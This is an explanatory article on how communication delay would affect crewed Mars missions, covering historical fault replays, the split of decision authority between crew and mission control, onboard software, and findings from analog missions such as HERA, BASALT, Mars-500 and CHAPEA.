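| About 3 seconds | Pilot the vehicle | Oversight, decision support, problem solving | 450,000 km |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Carry out complex tasks without live help | Decision support, problem solving | 0.75 to 1.5 million km |
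| 1 to 5 minutes | Make urgent decisions | Problem solving | 9 to 45 million km |
| About 10 minutes | Manage the ship, including faults of unknown cause | Analysis and strategy | 90 million km |

Mars never comes closer to Earth than 55.7 million kilometers, so communication delay would always require a crew there to make its own urgent decisions. For most of its stay, the crew would also have to manage the ship.

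The thresholds are rough. Wu calls them notional in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, and no crew has flown with a delay much longer than Apollo's three seconds. The thresholds also depend on the task. The scheme lists ultrasound scans guided by a doctor on Earth among the tasks that a delay of 5 to 10 seconds would disrupt. But Frank and colleagues cite a study in which experts guided beginners to good images with a delay of up to five seconds.

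Parisi and colleagues reviewed transcripts and records of real missions and considered how the same events would have gone with slower communication. During Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut to secure them before they snagged. With a 12-second round-trip delay, that warning might have come too late. Astronauts on the Moon may soon face such delays, because NASA expects its communications network to lengthen the round trip to between 5 and 14 seconds.

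After an explosion crippled Apollo 13's main spacecraft in 1970, controllers believed its last working fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar lander and transfer the navigation data to it, and the transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Controllers shortened the procedure as they read it out, while the astronauts repeated steps back and asked questions. A 12-second delay for each of 20 confirmations would have added four minutes. At Mars's greatest distance, the first answer would have arrived more than 20 minutes after the power ran out.

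### A cooling failure on the way to Mars

The most detailed replay starts with a fault on the International Space Station. On December 11, 2013, software shut down the pump in one of the station's two external cooling loops because the loop's ammonia had become too cold. The shutdown put about half the station's equipment at risk of overheating. Mission control restarted the pump and commanded a valve to bypass cooling completely, but the loop stayed too cold.

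*Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) examines how four astronauts on the way to Mars would handle a past fault in which a valve jammed partly open. No sensor measured the valve's position directly, so the software calculated it from the flow. Leaving the pump off could overheat the electronics, while running it could freeze a heat exchanger, which might then break and leak ammonia into the cabin.

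The timeline below assumes that signals take 20 minutes each way and that controllers need 15 minutes to work on a problem. *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) uses these figures for the first hour. The timeline also assumes that the crew works as fast as mission control did in 2013.

| Minutes after shutdown | On the ship | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
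| 0 to 1 | Pump stops; six alarms sound | Readings still look normal |
| 1 to 20 | Two astronauts restart the pump; two choose equipment to switch off | Readings still look normal |
| 20 | Crew continues | First alarms arrive |
| 30 | Loop is still too cold; more than 30 alarms have sounded | Controllers see minute 10 |
| 35 | Crew tests the valve | First advice leaves |
| 50 | Crew continues | News arrives that the restart has not worked |
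| 55 | First advice arrives | Controllers see minute 35 |
| 85 | First advice about the cold loop arrives | Controllers see minute 65 |

The advice that reaches the ship at minute 55 responds to an alarm at minute 0. Even if controllers use the latest readings they have when they send it, those readings are from minute 15 and are 40 minutes old when the advice arrives. However fast controllers work, the data behind their advice will be at least as old as the signal's round-trip time.

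Advice can also be wrong by the time it arrives. At minute 35, controllers might sensibly recommend restarting the pump. By the time they heard this, the crew would have already restarted it and found that the loop was still too cold, so restarting it again could increase the danger of freezing. Parisi and colleagues expect that controllers would not send commands to the valve themselves, because they would not know the ship's current state.

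The emergency would occupy all four crew members. One astronaut would carry out the restart while a second checked each step, as controllers do in Houston. The other two would have to work out which systems could overheat, and all four would have to keep Earth informed. Parisi and colleagues describe their own timeline, in which the crew finds the jammed valve within two hours, as optimistic.

Mission control can help much more once the ship is stable. If each exchange takes 55 minutes, the crew and controllers could complete about 26 a day. On the station, troubleshooting lasted a week before managers decided to replace the pump module, and the whole response took about two weeks. A large team on Earth could do most of that analysis for a Mars crew, but the astronauts would have to make the repair on a spacewalk, and they would need a spare pump.

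A long blackout around solar conjunction would remove even that help. Vera gives two weeks as the longest expected, while NASA's *Expanding the Human Factors Toolbox* (2025) gives three. If the pump failed at the start of a two-week blackout, the crew would be out of contact for about as long as the station's repair took. During that time, one more failure could end all cooling. The crew might do better to switch off equipment, rely on the remaining cooling loop and wait for Earth than to attempt a complicated repair alone. This crewed version of safe mode would work only if designers had given one loop enough capacity to keep people alive.

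The replay is an argument based on a real case, and nobody has yet tested it with a crew. In their review of research on delay, *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (2024), Parisi, McTigue and colleagues found no study in which people responded to a fault under the longest Mars delay.

### Who should decide what

The Ames researchers suggest a simple rule. Earth will always have more experts, so it should handle anything that can wait for a reply. This is the test of time to criticality that also applies to robotic spacecraft. It gives roughly this division:

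| Decision | Time available | Ship's part | Earth's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Seconds to an hour | Software acts first, then the crew | Helps once the ship is stable |
| Daily schedule | About a day | Crew changes the plan as needed | Drafts the next day's plan |
| Repairs | Hours to weeks | Crew makes the system safe and does the work | Finds the cause and designs the repair |
| Medical care | Minutes to months | Crew diagnoses and treats urgent cases | Advises on slower illnesses |
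| Science targets | Minutes on a walk, days between walks | Crew chooses on the spot | Sets priorities and studies results |
| Mission goals | Months or years | Crew may drop a goal to survive | Sets and changes goals |

Daily scheduling works well despite the delay. Mishkin and colleagues suggest that controllers could study the crew's reports and write the next day's plan while the astronauts sleep. But they estimate that a two-minute conversation with four questions and answers would take more than two and a half hours with a crew on Mars.

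Choosing science targets moves partly to the crew because astronauts use oxygen while they wait for Earth to reply. If each exchange with Earth takes 55 minutes, they could get at most six answers during a six-hour walk. Mishkin and colleagues imagine an astronaut asking a scheduling program whether there is enough oxygen and energy to climb a hill, sample a shiny boulder and return safely. The program would check the oxygen and energy, and the astronaut would decide whether the boulder was worth the climb.

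Medical care is harder to divide between mission control and the crew because a mild complaint can become an emergency. Starlust's *Healthcare on the Moon and beyond* reports that NASA is developing Earth-Independent Medical Operations, under which a crew might handle everything from diagnosis to treatment. Space station crews can return to Earth early if necessary. *ISS astronaut evacuation shouldn't interfere with upcoming Artemis 2 moon mission* (2026) describes NASA's decision in January 2026 to bring some astronauts home early because one had a medical problem. Vera notes that after the first three or four weeks of a Mars mission, getting home would take about a year.

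Crews have long held some authority over whether to continue a mission. NASA required space shuttle crews to be able to return to Earth within 24 hours if they lost contact for a long time. A Mars crew could cancel a landing or a spacewalk, but not the trip itself.

### What the crew would need

A crew can use its authority well only if it can tell what is wrong. In 2013, engineers studied the valve's history and manufacturing records, which were available only on the ground. A Mars ship would have to carry such records, along with software that could pick out the important readings from dozens of alarms.

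NASA has tested this shift on a small scale aboard the space station. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a seven-month test in which astronauts, instead of the usual ground teams, managed a water-quality analyzer and a set of laptops. The software monitored 22 readings from the analyzer, checked for 70 faults and proposed schedules. Together, the crew and software managed the analyzer correctly 88 percent of the time. That is encouraging for a first attempt, but it would be a poor rate for a cooling system, and engineers had described the faults in advance.

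Another tool let an astronaut start up a rack of experiments with one action. It sent 59 commands and checked 236 readings, work that normally took three flight controllers. Software like this can save a small crew a lot of time on routine jobs.

Written procedures help less with surprises. Vera points out that current ones are "one failure deep," meaning they are written as if everything else still works. The cooling procedure had steps for restarting the pump but none for dealing with a jammed valve.

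Training before launch can't fill the whole gap either. Wu reports that astronauts now train for about ten months for each month in space. At that rate, a three-year Mars mission would need 30 years of training, but flight operations experts think two years is the most NASA should consider. Crews would therefore have to learn many skills during the voyage, shortly before they needed them.

Even a crew that knows how to repair a fault may lack the spare parts to do it. Space station crews often replace a whole failed unit with a new one delivered by cargo ship. A Mars crew would get no deliveries on the way, so it might have to open the unit and replace a single part. Designers would need to make that part reachable and supply the tools, which adds mass.

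### Can four people replace eighty?

The main worry about giving a crew so much authority is that it would lack the ground's expertise. From 2001 to 2019, the space station had 33 urgent faults of unknown origin, or about 1.7 a year. If such faults occur independently at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in a time t is

p = 1 − e^(−rt)

If failures occur at the same rate as on the space station, the chance of at least one is about 73 percent during a nine-month trip to Mars and more than 99 percent during a three-year mission. NASA's model gives a chance of more than 99 percent for the trip alone, probably because it includes more kinds of failure.

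NASA also estimated how often the crew would have to respond successfully. With a success rate of 98 percent, the chance of losing the crew or the mission stayed above 1 percent. It fell below 0.1 percent only when the crew succeeded 99.985 percent of the time, or about one failure in 6,700 attempts. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate before launch. Even 33 successes in a row would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 9 percent.

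A larger crew would help with the work that moves from mission control, but every extra astronaut needs food, air and living space for years. NASA's model predicts that a Mars ship would need more than six people to get as many working hours as four people get on the space station, because the crew would take over tasks from the ground. Another model suggests that one astronaut inside could not safely do the work of the essential controllers during a technical spacewalk at the station's usual pace. The crew would have to slow down, automate some of the work or assign more people to it.

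Software could supply part of the missing expertise, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) warn against picturing a complete "MCC in a box" (MCC is the Mission Control Center). They thought a ship could carry only some of mission control's abilities, and that existing software could solve only problems similar to past ones. The second judgment is now outdated. AI models can reason through unfamiliar technical problems, so the case for an onboard adviser is much stronger than it was in 2019. The adviser would still have to run on the ship's computers and work from incomplete readings, such as the misleading valve position. NASA has asked companies what they could offer to detect and diagnose faults and plan a response without live help from Earth, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry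 input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*.

Flight controllers are divided too. Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current or former members of NASA's mission control for *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*. They asked each to recall a problem that several teams had solved together, then to consider how the teams would have managed on a Mars mission. Most or all expected crews to need more autonomy. One said, "The lunar delay is maybe a nuisance, but then the Martian delay is significant."

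About half of the controllers recommended more automation, partly because a few astronauts can't become experts in everything. One said, "software absolutely has to take care of your problems." Nearly half wanted more training before the mission, usually as an alternative to automation. Some of them distrusted automatic responses because engineers design these only for expected failures. "When the real vehicle breaks, it will look nothing like what we thought," one said. Another recalled a software update that caused a problem even though it had passed its tests.

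One interviewee described a compromise that fits the cooling case well. The crew would shut down the faulty equipment and switch to a backup, and mission control would then send a complete recovery plan for the crew to carry out. This gives the crew only a little more authority, but it requires a working backup.

The interviews record experienced people's opinions and can't show which approach is safer. Vera and colleagues argue that better hardware, AI, delayed help from Earth and more training would each not be enough alone. The cooling failure supports this, since a crew would have needed a spare pump, a quick diagnosis, the skill to do a spacewalk and, later, help from engineers on Earth.

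### Authority for people and authority for software

When a decision moves from Earth to the ship, either the crew or software could make it. Frank separates crew autonomy, which gives astronauts tools to run the ship themselves, from vehicle system management, which lets software run it when they are away or busy. In 2013, software on the International Space Station stopped a cooling pump without human approval, and people decided to restart it. On a Mars ship, designers could assign the restart decision to the crew or to software.

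Software has to act when a person would be too slow, and it can monitor thousands of readings continuously. People are better at noticing a smell or a strange noise, or judging that a sensor must be wrong. Vera wants crews to report what they notice and suggest explanations that the software can test. He also includes a way for them to stop an automatic action, although a tired astronaut could stop a correct one.

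The docking of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 involved the crew, mission control and the onboard software. As the capsule approached the space station, its thrusters began to fail. According to Wu, astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control but could not fully steer after four failed. Controllers worked out how to restart most of the thrusters, and the capsule then docked automatically. Wilmore had the authority to fly and the software could dock, but both depended on the controllers' diagnosis. Near Mars, the knowledge needed for such a diagnosis would already have to be on board.

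### Plans without dates

NASA has no official date for landing people on Mars, according to Space Daily's *NASA proposed Mars in the 1980s and Europe once aimed for 2033* (2026). Its planners have studied stays of 30 and 300 sols, and the National Academies' *A Science Strategy for the Human Exploration of Mars* (2026) outlines possible research based on those stays. Piontek and Luckey's *Overview of Crew Operations for Transit to Mars* puts a whole mission at 700 to 1,200 days.

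CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, before any crewed mission to Mars. SpaceX put Mars aside in February 2026 to concentrate on the Moon, according to Wicho (2026) in *SpaceX aparca lo de ir a Marte para centrarse en la Luna*, but in May it announced a two-year crewed flight past Mars on its Starship rocket, without giving a date. The passengers would include Chun Wang, who commanded an earlier private mission over Earth's poles. Starship has since reached orbit, but Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

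The crew of a Mars flyby would face nearly the same communication delay in an emergency as a crew on the surface, although they wouldn't land or choose rocks to collect. Lunar missions will give astronauts practice at complex work without live correction, but crews won't have to make urgent decisions alone unless NASA deliberately holds back messages from the ground.

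## Experiments on crews working under communication delay

Much of the case for giving a Mars crew more authority comes from replays of past faults. Researchers have also studied crews working under delay in analog missions, which are simulations on Earth or tests aboard a space station that reproduce some conditions of a distant mission. The researchers delay messages between the crew and the ground by a set time and observe what changes.

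Crews have usually finished their work despite the delay, but they have had more trouble talking to mission control. Some crews enjoyed the extra freedom, while their controllers struggled to keep up.

| Program | Place | Crew size | One-way delay | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station study | Low Earth orbit | 3 | 50 seconds | No delay |
| Autonomous Mission Operations | Mock habitat, Houston | 4 | 50 seconds and 5 minutes | Each other; new tools with current ones |
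| NEEMO | Undersea habitat, Florida | 6 | 50 seconds to 20 minutes | No delay, on some missions |
| BASALT | Lava fields, Hawaii | 4 | 5 and 15 minutes | Each other |
| Mars-500, 105-day pilot | Sealed chamber, Moscow | 6 | 20 minutes | No delay |
| Mars-500, 520 days | Sealed chamber, Moscow | 6 | 8 seconds to 12 minutes | Nothing |
| HI-SEAS | Dome on a volcano, Hawaii | 6 | 20 minutes | Nothing |
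| HERA | Sealed habitat, Houston | 4 | Up to 5 minutes | No delay, in some studies |
| CHAPEA | Sealed habitat, Houston | 4 | 5 to 20 minutes | Nothing |

### Task performance

NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations experiment measured how much work crews completed. In May and June 2012, Frank and colleagues ran four crews through two hours of a simulated flight home from an asteroid. An astronaut who had flown in space commanded each crew, three trainers or flight controllers filled the other places, and eight experienced people staffed mission control. The schedule had 12 activities, such as filling a water tank, inspecting the outside of the ship by camera and replacing air filters. Nothing went wrong in some runs, while in others a valve jammed open and a power converter later failed, or a crew member acted out a medical emergency.

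When the delay rose from 50 seconds to five minutes, crews completed about one fewer activity per run. Frank and colleagues were surprised to conclude that delay had no meaningful effect on how much the crews finished. The schedule probably explains this, because only some of the activities needed help from the ground and people could start another job while they waited. If each question depends on the last answer, a crew can ask at most 12 questions in two hours with a delay of five minutes each way. At the longest Mars delay, about 22 minutes each way, they would get two answers in that time.

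Crews using tools like those on the International Space Station rated their workload at 3.25 out of 10 with the shorter delay and 4.1 with the longer one. On this scale, a rating of 4 to 6 means the workload should come down. One crew member explained that people moved on to other tasks while waiting for mission control, which made it hard to keep their place in a procedure.

Delay disrupts work more when each step depends on an answer. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of experiments for NASA. In a 2014 laboratory study by Fischer and Mosier, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures when messages were delayed, mainly when they communicated by voice. However, the teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs.

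In a test at HERA, NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, teams had to route messages to the right destination. Four out of five messages arrived when there was no delay, but only one out of five arrived with a three-minute delay. If each condition had only five independent attempts, however, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 20% of the time.

### Fieldwork planned around the delay

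The BASALT field program avoided much of the waiting by dividing each excursion into phases. *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions* (Stevens, Kobs Nawotniak and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated Mars walks on lava fields. Two people searched for altered volcanic rock that microbes might inhabit, while two others supported them from a simulated base. The four could talk live, but scientists playing the role of a team on Earth heard them 5 or 15 minutes late and answered only by text.

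The two crew members outside first marked rocks that looked promising, then measured the best candidates, and finally took samples. Meanwhile, the scientists ranked the candidates on a "leaderboard" and sent the crew the top three to five before the next phase began. With a 15-minute delay each way, the crew had to wait at least half an hour after describing a rock to get the scientists' opinion of it, but they could look at other rocks in that time.

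Stevens and colleagues concluded that scientists on Earth could help a crew choose better samples even with a Mars-length delay, provided the crew knew enough science to describe what they found. The samples were for a real research project, so the choices mattered. But every walk had a delay, so BASALT cannot show how much science a crew loses without live support.

The shorter delay was harder on the scientists. According to Karasinski and colleagues, with five minutes each way they made "frantic" decisions while trying to influence the walk as it happened. With the longer delay they accepted that they had less influence and took a more measured approach. During NEEMO, a series of NASA missions to an undersea habitat, scientists also reported that they needed better tools to respond within five minutes than within ten. A moderately shorter delay may therefore help little if it encourages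 people on Earth to try to direct work that still moves too fast for them.

### Communication with the ground

Only one of the 15 studies that Karasinski and colleagues considered most relevant was done in orbit. In that study, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016), three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay each way. After each task, they rated their performance, mood and communication.

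The astronauts completed every task, and the researchers reported no significant harm to the station's operations. But according to a summary by Karasinski and colleagues, the astronauts rated their wellbeing significantly lower for the delayed tasks, as both they and ground staff did the quality of communication. Participants also linked the delay to stress and frustration.

The delayed tasks differed from the others, which weakens the comparison. Only weekly cleaning appeared in both groups. The other delayed tasks were maintaining a spacesuit, loading a cargo ship and replacing broken medical research equipment, while three of the six tasks without a delay were scientific experiments. An awkward repair could have lowered the ratings even with live support.

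Other features of the study probably made the delay seem milder than it would be near Mars. The researchers delayed voice, text and video but not the station's sensor data, so controllers could still see the current state of the equipment. Some tasks also needed little conversation. The astronauts suggested adding harder tasks and a full day of delay, because a busy crew that falls behind in the morning may fall further behind by evening.

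In the 2012 Houston experiment, crews and controllers both found coordination harder with a five-minute delay than with a 50-second one. At the longer delay, anyone who misheard an instruction had to wait at least ten minutes for it to be repeated. One crew member wrote everything down because a request to repeat it might come after they had forgotten the details. Messages from different speakers also overlapped or arrived out of order. Even so, people spent about the same amount of time talking at both delays.

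The pattern is different on longer missions. In interviews with Karasinski and colleagues, people described a shift from voice and video to text as delay increased, with messages becoming longer, less frequent and more carefully worded. HERA crew members ignored messages from the ground that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task. This sensibly saves time, but a controller who gets no reply cannot tell whether the crew has rejected the advice, missed it or already done the job.

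### Mood and isolation

The 105-day pilot for Mars-500, a Russian-led simulation of a flight to Mars, produced almost the opposite result from the station study. Its crew reported better moods and more freedom to plan their work during the period with a delay, but they also gained much more authority over their schedule in that period. Karasinski and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the added authority. The crew may have disliked the delay but enjoyed the freedom more.

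The main Mars-500 mission, in 2010 and 2011, confined six men to a 550-cubic-meter chamber for 520 days. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on their rest and activity, which wrist monitors tracked throughout. The communication delay changed as the simulated ship moved away from Earth and back, but all six men experienced the same changes, so poor sleep might have been a reaction to the delay, the confinement, crewmates or the time already spent inside.

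HI-SEAS has the same limitation. Its crews lived in a dome on the Mauna Loa volcano with a 20-minute delay and, according to HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy*, almost full authority over their operations. An eight-month study there was designed to examine a change from low to high crew autonomy. That could help show how mission control should hand over work, but it would not isolate the effect of delay. Karasinski and colleagues identified 15 studies that varied the delay and reported its effects, and none of them took place at HI-SEAS.

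HERA crew members and researchers described fewer distractions, less micromanagement and closer bonds within the crew under communication delay, but also severe loneliness in some cases, depending on how well the crew got along. With a Mars delay, most family contact was by email, so crews missed hearing voices and treasured recordings from home.

*Fly Me to the Moon* (Dev, Moody and colleagues, 2025) tested family contact with much shorter delays. Its 35 participants were similar in age and background to astronauts, and each had a relative who lived elsewhere. Every pair held six weekly video calls, with one-way delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds. The calls improved relationships at every delay, but those with delays of eight seconds or more helped relationships and individual wellbeing less than live calls did. All the delays made communication worse. The pairs could call each other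 normally between sessions, so the results may understate the strain on a family limited to delayed calls for months.

CHAPEA, NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog, has run two year-long missions. The first ended in July 2024. On October 19, 2025, four more volunteers entered a 3D-printed habitat of about 158 square meters, according to NASA. They left on October 31, 2026, after 378 days. Loggins (2026) reports in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* that they had no real-time calls with family or friends during the mission.

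IFLScience's *Simulated Martian Crew Passes 200th Day While Experiencing Loss Of Signal* describes how the second crew worked with delays of 5 to 20 minutes and, around their 200th day, a simulated two-week loss of signal. Communication pauses at solar conjunction last about as long. The crew also grew crops, operated robots, maintained the habitat and dealt with simulated equipment failures. NASA planned two weeks of debriefs after they left, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026), but detailed results will take longer. The most useful result would be a comparison of the crew's work and mood before, during and after the loss of signal, since their surroundings stayed the same.

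### Relations with mission control

Ground controllers can feel the crew's freedom as a loss of control. People interviewed by Karasinski and colleagues said that mission control had to play "catch up" with the crew and that delay weakened the bond between them. Grace's *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control* examined data from the space station and from analog missions with delays of up to 20 minutes. Controllers had trouble understanding what crews needed and keeping track of what was happening, so their help became less consistent. Crews then relied on them less, because asking Earth was not always the most efficient way to get an answer.

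This could become hard to reverse, because a crew that stops asking questions also stops giving the ground the context it needs for good advice, which is likely to make the next answer less useful. According to the interviews, relationships formed before a mission seem to help, but researchers have not measured how much.

In a later simulation at the Moscow facility, Fischer and Mosier found that delay had little effect on the crew's sense of unity with mission control. That sense of unity may instead have declined as the mission went on, especially after the midpoint. Researchers who introduce a delay late in a mission and compare ratings from before and after can easily mistake ordinary fatigue for an effect of delay.

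*External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* compares messages from the 520-day crew with those from two later crews in Moscow, whose missions lasted 17 and 120 days. The 520-day crew was all male, while the later crews each had three women and three men. With so few crews, researchers cannot tell which of these differences changed the way people communicated.

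### Text messages and better software

Frank and colleagues also tested remedies by having each crew repeat its combinations of delay and scenario with several new tools. The crew and ground could now send text messages as well as talk. Electronic procedures let controllers see which step each crew member had reached. Other software diagnosed faults in the power system and recommended a response.

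With these tools, crew workload no longer rose with the delay. At a five-minute delay, workload averaged just above 3, compared with 4.1 without the tools. Both sides also found coordination easier, and they talked less. Total communication fell even when the researchers counted text messages as speech at two words per second. Text accounted for about 11 percent of communication at the 50-second delay and 13 percent at five minutes. The number of completed activities barely changed.

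The experiment cannot show how much each tool contributed, because crews received them all at once, but participants' comments give some idea. Crew members liked text because they could finish what they were doing and read the message later. Electronic procedures saved controllers from asking how far the crew had got. The fault software sometimes guided a crew member through a whole procedure before the ground's confirmation arrived.

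Controllers had mixed feelings about the new tools that let a crew work alone. Some said text reduced their workload, while others complained of having to watch two text windows as well as the voice channels. For controllers in the four busiest positions, workload appeared to rise with the delay whether or not they had the tools, though the statistical evidence was marginal.

Practice may explain part of the improvement. Every crew used the current tools first and the new ones second, with the same delays and kinds of scenario. The medical emergencies began with similar symptoms, although only one was a kidney stone. If half the crews had started with the new tools, the researchers could have separated the benefit of the tools from that of practice.

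### Message protocols and scheduling tools

Mosier and Fischer developed communication protocols, which are cheaper than new software, by studying teams of students who had to repair a simulated system failure while sorting "asteroid samples" and recording readings every five minutes. Each team completed two 90-minute sessions, one with a communication delay and one without, according to San Francisco State University's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges*. The researchers then looked at how the successful teams communicated.

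Protocols for delayed communication help people keep track of the topic and order of messages. Suppose a controller sends "close it now" while the crew is working on two valves. When the message arrives five minutes later, the crew may have closed one valve and opened the other. A message that includes the name of the valve and the time of the reading behind the advice is much safer.

Mosier and Fischer tested the protocols on NEEMO and HERA missions. Trained crew members rated their exchanges with mission control as equally effective on days with and without a delay, while untrained members rated them considerably lower on days with a delay. Controllers were less satisfied. They described crew members, apparently those without the training, who did not follow procedures properly and needed time-consuming help, and they said that delay made it harder to assert themselves. The training therefore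 seems to improve crews' experience of communication, but ratings alone do not show that trained crews made fewer mistakes.

There is less evidence that scheduling tools help. BASALT teams used Playbook, a program that displays the schedule and handles messages between people with different delays. The researchers varied the delay and the data rate but not the tools, so they did not measure how much Playbook or the leaderboard helped. The Mars-500 pilot crew liked having more freedom to plan their work, but that is little evidence of whether a particular program helps a crew write a better schedule.

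Braided Communications, a British company, has studied Space Braiding, its own tool for delayed conversations, under a European Space Agency contract. No other organization delivered results under that contract, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Delays that few people have tested

NASA's review found large gaps in the research. In its first version, Parisi and colleagues sorted 32 results from 22 papers by delay:

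| One-way delay | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 3 |
| 5 seconds, similar to future lunar missions | 1 |
| 30 seconds to 22 minutes | 28 |

The only result at a lunar delay came from air traffic controllers, who found a five-second delay in talking to drone pilots less acceptable than a one-second delay. Their task, giving clearances to aircraft, is quite unlike guiding a repair. The 2025 update covered 52 studies from 48 papers, but only 15 were relevant to spaceflight and examined the effects of delay, and just two of those used lunar delays. The reviewers excluded remote medicine and robotics, which may account for some of the shortage.

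Results from experiments with Mars-length delays may not apply to lunar missions. People facing a five-minute delay know that normal conversation is impossible and usually change how they work, but with a five-second delay they may keep talking normally, interrupt each other and act before a correction arrives. Parisi and colleagues planned a laboratory study with delays of 0 to 10 seconds, and NASA planned lunar delays for two HERA campaigns. However, Karasinski and colleagues report that flight operations staff consider delay a lower priority for lunar missions.

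Four papers in the first review examined how people solve problems under a Mars delay, and all four used a delay of five minutes each way. With a one-way delay of 22 minutes, an answer would take more than four times as long. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (2025) describes an exploratory study that used a 20-minute delay during a 21-day simulation. The study tested mission controllers in both routine and abnormal conditions, but it did not examine how the delay affects crews.

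### Small crews and simulated danger

The most realistic experiments have tested crews the least severely. Space station managers chose a 50-second delay because they thought it would not endanger operations, and they worried about delaying help on dangerous tasks. In Houston, researchers could safely make equipment fail, but nobody's life depended on the repair. They introduced the first fault 30 minutes into the run and the second 45 minutes later, whereas a real fault might appear while the crew slept or have a cause no designer had considered.

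Volunteers also know they can leave. The Straits Times' *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) quotes the second CHAPEA crew's medical officer, Ellen Ellis, describing "analogue astronauts living in captivity of our own free will." Being free to leave probably makes isolation easier to bear than it would be on a ship months from home. Inexperience may have the opposite effect, because volunteers know their equipment and controllers less well than astronauts would. Karasinski and colleagues' interviewees thought delay affected high-performing crews less if they had prepared well.

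HERA is better suited to repeating experiments because its missions are short. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* draws on 52 people from three HERA campaigns, in 13 crews of four that each spent 45 days inside. With several crews, researchers can give some a new tool and others the old one, which a program with one crew a year cannot do.

The best-supported finding so far is that delay makes it harder for a crew and the ground to coordinate. The Houston experiment, the space station study and interviews with HERA crews all support it. BASALT and NEEMO scientists both found a five-minute delay difficult. Mosier and Fischer's protocols have worked in two kinds of habitat, though they tested the protocols themselves. The evidence for lower wellbeing on the space station comes from three astronauts, and the evidence for better moods with more freedom comes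 from a single crew of six in Moscow.
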